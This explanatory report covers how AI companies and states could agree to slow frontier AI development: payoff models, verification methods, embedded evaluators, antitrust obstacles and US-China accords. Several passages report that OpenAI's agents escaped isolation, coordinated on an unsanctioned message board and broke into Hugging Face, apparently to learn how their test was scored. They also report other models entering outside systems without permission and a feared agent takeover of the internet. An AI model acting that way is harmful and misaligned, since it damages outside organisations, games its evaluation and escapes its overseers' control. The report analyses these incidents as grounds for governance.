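Abundance could therefore greatly reduce the share of the prize that must be promised to the loser in the payoff example. Suppose each side starts with a wealth of 1, the prize is 1,000, and a disaster leaves both with what they had. If both value wealth logarithmically, promising the loser about 8% of the prize is enough to make mutual pausing stable, compared with 39% if they value every unit equally. Keeping that promise would reduce the winner's gain in satisfaction by only about 1%, so even a modest concern for its reputation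 or for public opinion at home might be enough to make it keep its word.

Status and power are harder to share. Drexler thinks great wealth could make low status less painful, since everyone could live well even if some people were far richer. He accepts that the desire for power over others remains a problem. He also says one side's resources need not threaten the other's security, because defence can be stable even between unequal sides, but he leaves most of that argument for elsewhere. The argument matters a great deal here because a loser with 8% of the prize would be about 80 times richer than before, but a winner that had started as its equal would have more than 11 times as much as the loser.

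## Checking that others keep an agreement

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. A joint lab and a promise to pay only those rivals that paused both depend on it. Roussel and colleagues note that without verification, a moratorium on superintelligence could be infeasible even if it were in every state's interest.

Verification doesn't have to catch every breach, but it has to make a serious one likely to be discovered while the other side can still respond, without exposing too many secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, describes the ideal as a scheme that lets one party confirm that another is following the rules while keeping both parties' most important secrets safe.

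### When cheating pays

Return to the payoff example with a 15% chance of disaster, and suppose A and B have agreed to pause, which is worth 50 to each. If A races in secret and B never finds out, A can expect 76.5. If B finds out at once, it races too, and A can expect 42.5 minus any further penalty F, such as sanctions. If q is the chance that B finds out, cheating is worth

76.5 − q(34 + F).

A keeps the agreement if this is no more than 50, so q must be at least 26.5/(34 + F).

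| Further penalty | Chance of detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78% |
| 20 | 49% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 20% |

A heavy penalty can make up for weak inspections, but only if a country tempted to cheat believes that the other side would impose it. The other side may hesitate if the evidence is ambiguous, since sanctions would hurt it too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests responding in steps, from a request for clarification to a demand that the suspect data centres stop work temporarily. An agreement can also treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a breach in itself.

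Late detection may not deter cheating. Suppose B finds out only when A would have a 70% chance of winning even if B raced. A can then expect 0.7 × 0.85 × 100 = 59.5, so without a further penalty it would cheat even if it were certain to be caught. To deter A without such a penalty, B has to find out before A's chance of winning passes about 59%.

A government that wants to cheat can also choose how, so a system of checks is roughly as strong as its weakest part, as Baker and colleagues point out. If inspectors would catch 95% of false reports about known data centres but only 40% of hidden data centres, the government will hide one and face a 40% chance of detection. Three independent ways of finding hidden sites, each with a 40% chance of success, would raise this to 78%. In practice, they would not be fully independent, because a government that hides a building from satellites will probably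 choose its staff carefully as well.

### A treaty with inspections and one without

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side declared where its missiles were. The other side's inspectors counted them, watched their destruction, and could return at short notice to look for more. Inspectors also lived beside one missile factory in each country and monitored what left it. The Soviet factory still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans used X-ray equipment to tell the two apart. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

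The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and kept the missile, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. American intelligence had detected the missile without inspectors, but the penalty was too weak to make Russia give it up.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, had no inspection system. A country that suspected another could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its weapons programme, hiding much of it inside Biopreparat, an organization that officially did civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected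 otherwise but couldn't prove it. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989.

Inspections explain only part of the difference. Missiles are large and come from a few factories, while a plant that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax, so biological inspectors would have had a harder job. Mikhail Gorbachev also wanted better relations with the West at the time of the INF Treaty, which helped make its inspections possible. But Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin School, argue that new ways of verifying missiles helped make the treaty itself possible.

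The lack of inspections also left honest countries unable to prove their honesty. The United States had ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

AI shares features with both cases. Advanced chips, like missiles, are physical objects made in a few factories. Algorithms are more like germs, because they are easy to copy and hide, and most of their uses are harmless.

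### Counting and locating chips

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could begin almost immediately by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips, and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. This would show how much computing a country could do, but not what it was using the chips for, and it would miss undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres, because developers are learning to train one model across many sites.

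Chips could also report their location. A chip would exchange signed messages with servers in known places, and its reply time would limit how far away it could be. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds. A country could prove roughly where its chips were without letting foreigners into its buildings. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make another device answer in its place, and today's chips probably need better protection against this.

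### Satellites and power meters

A state can look for large data centres without anybody's permission. The forum post *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists satellite images, heat and unusual electricity use among the possible ways to find them. Governments can use these methods now, and might find a large site that a rival had not declared. But electricity use is a poor guide to whether a site is training a new model or running an existing one, because both take a lot of power.

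Sensors inside a data centre could help inspectors check whether its owner had declared all the computing done there. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which can do 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the inspectors' estimate of the total could be wrong by 5%, the owner could hide 360,000 chip-hours, the equivalent of 500 chips running all month. Owners of twenty such sites could together hide the work of 10,000 chips. Baker and colleagues list the sensors, and ways of interpreting their readings, among the things researchers still have to develop.

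### Checking declared training runs

A developer could declare the data and code it used in a training run, along with copies of the model saved along the way, so that inspectors could check what the chips were doing. The inspectors would then repeat randomly chosen stretches of the run and see whether they got the same results. If 10% of the stretches were falsely declared and the inspectors repeated 20, they would have an 88% chance of finding at least one false stretch.

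Neither China nor the United States would hand over its best models for inspection. Harack and colleagues propose cryptographic commitments, which are short strings calculated from a piece of data. A commitment doesn't reveal the data, but it will no longer match if anyone changes the data. Equipment in an AI developer's data centre would produce commitments as the work went on. The developer would later bring the full data to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and still guarded. Software there would confirm that the data matched the commitments and run the agreed tests, and only the results would leave the building.

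The commitments could come from security features inside the chips. Some leading chips already have such features, and the UK AI Security Institute has used them with Anthropic in a pilot of confidential safety tests. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could defeat the current versions, and replacing enough of the old chips with new ones would take several years. The commitments could also come from separate devices attached to the chips or to the network between them. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install these in as little as several months, while Scher and Thiergart expected one version to need up to two years of design and testing. Baker and colleagues warn that cheats could probably get round both kinds of hardware until research advances substantially.

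A simpler method is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a slow connection to the outside. Such a group could answer users' questions, since text takes up little space, but its outside connection would be too slow for it to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the wiring but not the code, and existing technology would need only minor changes. The method would work less well if developers found ways to train across many sites while exchanging less data.

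Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Counting from the report's publication, that would be 2030, which may be too late. They are more optimistic about projects that pool resources, such as a joint lab, because members can see how a shared institution uses what they contribute, though they cannot see what other members do elsewhere.

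Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often make up for missing technology. Governments that needed an agreement next year could send in more inspectors instead of waiting for better chips, if they were willing to let the inspectors see more.

### Relying on insiders

Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology and could reveal almost any kind of violation. Baker and colleagues consider them among the most readily available methods but are unsure how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

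A secret project is more likely to be exposed when more people know about it. If each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure is 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20. As AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project may need fewer people.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a discouraging precedent for relying on whistleblowers. It employed tens of thousands of people, many of whom didn't know its full purpose, yet no senior scientist defected for well over a decade. Whistleblowers are probably more useful in a country where they can talk to journalists and change jobs than in one where their families might be punished.

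### Evaluators inside AI companies

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called them the key step in verifying any commitment to pacing and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

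Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, soon made a similar pledge. More than 100 researchers and others then signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signers ask companies to give evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees, control over what they write, and protection from retaliation. They also say evaluators should accept no payment that depends on their findings, and each company should host several organizations and let them disagree publicly.

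Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

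Outsiders could not have made this estimate from public information alone. But its wide range makes a limit on the pace of development hard to check. If an agreement had allowed Anthropic to improve its models at no more than 1.5 times the earlier rate, METR could not have said with confidence whether the company had broken it. Evaluators may find it easier to check rules about particular actions, such as running a required test before starting a training run.

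Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require METR to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked why, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work.

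OpenAI started a more limited pilot in November with four organizations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at the company, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. The evaluators get access to what OpenAI agrees they need for each study. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot fell short of the pledge but welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to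 run it at all.

Embedded evaluators are already at work, but the companies largely set the terms and could keep a secret project away from them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has since proposed making embedded evaluators part of AI safety law, which would give companies less say over the terms. Rival states would find such access much harder to accept, because an American evaluator with an employee's access to a Chinese lab would look like a spy.

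### Secrets that inspectors could take home

A country that reveals enough to prove it is keeping an agreement may make itself less secure, a problem Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. The problem is worse for AI than it was for missiles. Inspectors who counted missiles at a Soviet base could not take the weapons with them, but someone who learned how a rival trains its models might remember enough to help copy the method.

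Some secrets matter less than governments might think. A list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors can later visit the data centres without seeing the equipment. They are much less hopeful about checking compliance with rules on AI-enabled weapons, and expect verification to remain limited even after five years of work.

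### Small sites and better algorithms

The system that Baker and colleagues describe covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. A state could try to cheat by spreading the work over many smaller sites. Inspectors could monitor smaller data centres too, but they would then have to visit many more places that have nothing to do with advanced AI. Harack and colleagues add that the most powerful gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialized AI chips, so a strict agreement might have to cover these gaming chips too.

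Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one. A government that secretly kept a copy of a dangerous model might be able to do harm with it while using too little power for meters to detect. Baker and colleagues think security features in the chips, or devices on the network between them, might detect this, but those are among the methods that need the most work.

Better algorithms make an agreement harder to check over time. Suppose they halve the number of chips needed for a given result each year. A system that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take 625 in four years, so a rule that covered only sites with more than 1,000 chips would no longer catch it. If algorithms improved twice as fast, that would happen within two years. Researchers could also keep looking for better algorithms during a pause on large training runs, since some experiments need few chips.

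Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't keep a given capability out of reach forever, but it could give governments time to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before others can build such systems. If they needed longer, governments could limit chip production, and perhaps also the largest experiments on new algorithms, though Baker and colleagues warn that this would be costly.

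## Agreements among AI companies

AI companies can agree on some things without waiting for a treaty or for better ways to check on each other. The easiest agreement is to share what they learn about safety. They can also adopt common standards, limit how fast they all develop AI, or promise to stop competing once one of them is close to building advanced AI.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield name five conditions that make cooperation between companies more likely. One is trust, and the other four correspond to the payoffs in the example of racing and pausing, shown here in parentheses. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they gain a lot when they all cooperate (50), lose little by cooperating alone (8.5), gain little by defecting alone (76.5), and do badly when they all defect (42.5). A company that pauses alone loses so much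 that a pause is hard to agree on, but more modest agreements expose companies to much smaller losses.

### From sharing findings to slowing down

A company that warns a rival about a dangerous flaw gives up very little. It may even gain, because an accident at the rival could lead to lawsuits and new rules for both companies. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for unsafe behaviour and published the results. Companies have more reason to keep a safety method secret if it also improves their products.

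Common standards are a greater burden. If a standard requires three months of tests before each release, a company that follows it alone gives its rivals a three-month head start every time, so each company will want to know that the others are following the standard too.

A joint limit on the pace of development requires even more of companies. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops working on it and notifies the others, who stop working on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. In the loosest version, each company decides for itself whether to pause, under pressure from the public. In the strictest, the companies sign a contract with each other.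 In a third, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and decides when the companies must pause.

The loosest form of agreement among AI companies has a poor record. No company carried out the six-month pause that the 2023 open letter called for because, according to Felstead, none could be confident the others would follow. In mid-2026 Anthropic said it expected it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A player in a stag hunt would likewise cooperate if assured that the others would, but the statement doesn't commit Anthropic to anything until another developer verifiably acts first.

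### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. It said it would settle the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

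A deal like this can benefit both sides. Suppose A is far ahead in a race with a 15% risk of disaster, and B has only a 10% chance of winning. If winning safely is worth 100 and any other outcome is worth nothing, A expects 76.5 and B expects 8.5. If B drops out and A uses the extra time to cut the risk to 5%, A expects 95. A gains 18.5, which is more than enough to compensate B for the 8.5 it gives up. But the Charter doesn't ask the leader for any payment, and paying a competitor to leave the market could easily break antitrust law. Without payment, OpenAI would have to give up its chance because it feared a disaster or didn't much mind who won.

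The promise binds only OpenAI, and OpenAI decides whether the trigger has come. This had become a practical question by 2026. That July, OpenAI's chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter stating that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the race. OpenAI kept competing, and on September 29 it unveiled a large set of new products. OpenAI could say, without breaking its promise, that Anthropic wasn't close enough, wasn't clearly ahead, or didn't share its values. A rival has little reason to slow down in return for a promise this flexible. The promise would be stronger if OpenAI had named an outside judge.

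### The Hugging Face break-in and the employees' letter

The events of 2026 began in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and attacked other outside systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

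Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI needed no agreement to pause, since the danger had appeared in its own systems. Anthropic has also reported four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed an incident of its own.

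*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on July 28, signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter was not binding. The tools would make a slowdown possible, but the signatories did not ask for one.

The letter may still have built some trust. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. In a stag hunt, it matters that each side knows the other is worried, and that each knows the other knows this. But the signers were individuals, and a company's researchers may be more willing to slow down than its investors.

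### Amodei's September essay and the replies

On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and partly because of the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He thought even an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

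The essay sets out three steps. First, each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and unilaterally. It named no penalty for breaking this commitment, so the main consequence of doing so would be embarrassment.

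*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of rival companies replied within hours. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right." Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development, and added his pledge on evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Altman later said progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

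These replies bound the companies to very little. Nobody said how much slower progress should be or who would measure it, so a company could race ahead and still claim to be pacing. But the replies showed that four rivals were willing to say the same thing in public. A few days later, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

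### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta) put their names to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its title from Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks of companies developing the most advanced models:

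- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release.
- A team inside the company checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of the four layers limits how fast a company develops AI, so the accord is about common standards rather than pacing.

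It could still catch real failures. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organizations' computers. A board committee that heard directly from auditors might have acted on those warnings. But the accord creates no legal duties, so any action would depend on the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says only that laws may eventually make sense. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei described it to reporters as "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks seemed to regard the matter as settled.

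### Amodei's proposals for a law

In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress to make much of this compulsory. His outline covers risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing more generally. It would bind every leading developer under American law, including companies that had promised nothing. The government could block risky training runs. Companies would also remain liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had complied with the new law. Mowshowitz (2026) explains and supports this liability rule in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

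The most original part is the speed limit, under which a company that had built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) mentions in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Anthropic already follows a 14-day version.

Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each new model. A 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle by half, to 180 days. If AI did so much of the research that the next model took only 30 days, the same wait would triple the cycle, to 90 days. The rule would therefore slow development most during an intelligence explosion. The effect would be smaller if the company could keep making progress with its older models while it waited. Anthropic's 14 days would lengthen a 30-day cycle by less than half.

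A law would solve several problems that companies' promises don't, but Congress hasn't passed one. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and several of their leaders have called for sweeping action. Trump rejected calls for regulation in September and could veto a bill.

### Why a slowdown looks like a cartel

Two AI companies could profit from agreeing to improve their models more slowly, even if AI were perfectly safe. Suppose each takes in $30 billion a year from subscribers and spends $20 billion improving its models, because whichever falls behind loses customers. If they agree to spend only $15 billion each, each keeps an extra $5 billion, and customers pay the same for models that improve more slowly.

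Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements like this. Courts usually judge an agreement between competitors by weighing its benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But if an agreement limits output, they ordinarily condemn it without considering any justification. Felstead warns that a court might put a joint pause in this category, since the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

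Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be an acceptable defence. A society of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by its members, arguing that such bidding would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law assumes that competition serves the public. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI companies because the danger from AI falls largely on people who aren't customers, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that.

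A pause is more likely to hold if companies commit to it, notify each other, allow checks and punish cheating, but each of these steps also helps a plaintiff prove that there was an agreement. The version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme in which each company decides for itself is legally safest, but it gives companies the least assurance about their rivals. Felstead's earlier *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that the fear of a lawsuit may also discourage joint testing and information sharing that would clearly be beneficial.

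### The lawsuit and the waiver

Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions worth less. They want an injunction and treble damages. If a slowdown cost 10 million subscribers $1 a month each, treble damages for one year would be $360 million, three times the $120 million loss.

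The complaint relies on public statements and press reports. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, and Altman had replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs present Amodei's remark as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

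The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, or object to a company slowing down by itself. Their case seems weakest on what the companies agreed to, since nobody set a pace. A court could see the replies to Amodei as four executives sharing an opinion. The weeks of private work between three of the companies may matter more, depending on what those companies discussed. Whatever the outcome, the suit gives executives a reason to say less to each other in public, although public statements are one of their few ways to build trust.

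A waiver would remove this obstacle, but it has powerful opponents. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. An American waiver wouldn't protect the companies in Europe, and the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004 (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

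Felstead suggested in Lawfare that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance saying they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. That would help with shared findings and perhaps with standards, but less with a joint slowdown, because private plaintiffs and state governments could still sue. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, since companies that stop because the law requires it are not conspiring. The White House Accord probably doesn't offer the same protection, because it is voluntary.

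### Whether the rules would protect incumbents

Regulatory capture is what happens when an industry shapes its own regulation to serve itself. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their call would look like "just another bid for regulatory capture". Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would be setting limits for everyone. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he wasn't worried enough to delay its stock market listing. (OpenAI did postpone its own, which Altman attributed to safety work.)

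Rules can favour large companies. An audit that costs $20 million is 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales, but 20% for one with $100 million. If every company has to slow down by the same proportion, the leader also stays ahead for longer.

Amodei replies in part that Anthropic has acted first. It took on evaluators and a waiting period before any law required them, and he writes that it has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He also wants to keep companies' legal liability intact and let states pass stricter laws, which an incumbent seeking protection would not normally request. As for Sacks's dare, a company in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do it alone.

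The design of the rules matters more than Amodei's motives, which remain unclear. Lawmakers could exempt small developers until they train models as powerful as the leaders'. They could also apply a speed limit only above a certain level of capability. The leader would reach that level first and have to slow down while its rivals caught up, so the limit would shrink its lead rather than protect it. Gomez's objection applies more strongly to a private pact under a waiver than to a law that outsiders can help write. Karpf adds that supervisors inside banks are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines, so a legal requirement might also keep AI companies from choosing lenient evaluators.

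Amodei hopes that a successful and careful company will pull the rest of the industry towards better practices, in what he calls a race to the top, but he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz, who thinks even Anthropic's best practices are badly inadequate, doubts that the improvement in practices is worth the acceleration.

### Developers who stay outside

An agreement among the leading AI companies can start without every developer, because the newest dangers appear in the most advanced systems, but the developers outside it must be some way behind. Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those in authoritarian countries, above all China.

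If the members of a pact slow their AI development until outsiders catch up, the extra time they gain for safety work equals their initial lead, however much they slow down. Suppose they are six months ahead and agree to develop AI at half speed. They lose half a month of their lead every month, so the outsiders catch up after a year. In that year the members make progress that would otherwise have taken six months, so they gain six months. At a quarter of full speed, the outsiders would catch up after eight months, and the members would have made two months of progress, again gaining six months.

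The members may have more time than this if outsiders depend on them for ideas. If half of the outsiders' progress comes from copying the leaders, that progress slows when the leaders slow down, and the same lead gives them twelve months instead of six. Members could try to extend this time by keeping their discoveries about capabilities secret, although that would make it harder for them to check on each other.

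Among developers outside an agreement, those that release open-weight models are the hardest to deal with, because anyone can download the weights. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a model on its own computers can switch the model off, but nobody can recall published weights, and users can remove the safeguards. An agreement that leaves out open-weight developers therefore delays public access to a dangerous ability only to the extent that it slows those developers too.

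Some companies that publish weights might accept tests before release, since an attack using their model would damage their reputation. American law could require these tests of developers in the United States, including those that hadn't signed an agreement. But the strongest open-weight models now come from China, where agreements between American companies and laws passed by Congress can't stop a training run.

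## Agreements among states

Only the Chinese government can stop a training run in China, and it has little reason to do so while American companies continue theirs. An agreement between states could change that, and it needn't begin with a halt to training. The table lists six kinds of agreement, from least to most demanding.

| Agreement | What it could prevent | Who must join | What a state gives up |
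|---|---|---|---|
| Channel for reporting incidents | A crisis that starts when one state mistakes another's accident for an attack | The two states concerned | Some secrecy about its own failures |
| Shared testing standards | The release of models with dangers that known tests would find | States with leading developers | Little, if each state runs its own tests |
| Limits on particular uses | The use in question, such as letting AI launch an attack | States able to use AI in that way | Some military freedom |
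| Limits on training | The building of more dangerous systems | The United States and China, then every country with many chips | Control over its largest data centres |
| Joint project | A race between the members, if they close their own projects | States with leading developers | Sole control of its best AI |
| World authority | Dangerous development anywhere | Nearly every state | The final say over AI on its own territory |

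An agreement to limit AI training needs many members because developers outside it can catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

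By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to set up an incident channel. They had also planned talks on testing and, according to an American official, reached an understanding about military uses.

### What the United States and China have agreed

After Xi Jinping visited Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026, each government published its own list of results. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American version, which is nearly identical except that it calls the technology "super intelligence". The White House said both sides had agreed to use this term (Berkowitz,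 *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

Officials have since described more than these clauses contain. China's foreign minister said the two leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a November speech in which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of them. Both men may have described the talks accurately, but neither government could hold the other to these points by citing the September clauses. The dialogue also includes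 no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes.

The incident channel could still be useful. If American AI agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into a Chinese power company, China might take this for an attack. Washington could call promptly to explain what had happened, but a government that had attacked on purpose would also claim it was an accident. The explanation would be more believable if it came with records Chinese engineers could check.

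Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents would count. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The channel also depends on someone answering, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The September summit addressed this problem with an agreement between the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

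### The Shenzhen meeting and the new chip controls

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This account comes from one side and leaves the scope of the understanding unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes an interview in which Bessent referred both to "any military decisions" and to "major" operations. A drone that picks its own target would fall under the first phrase but might not fall under the second. He also did not explain whether a person must approve each strike or only start the operation.

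A firmer precedent dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this in their summaries of the meeting. A broader rule would be hard to verify, because an observer can't easily tell whether a person or a program chose a target. It might still help if each government already wants to keep people in charge and mainly fears that the other will gain speed by removing them.

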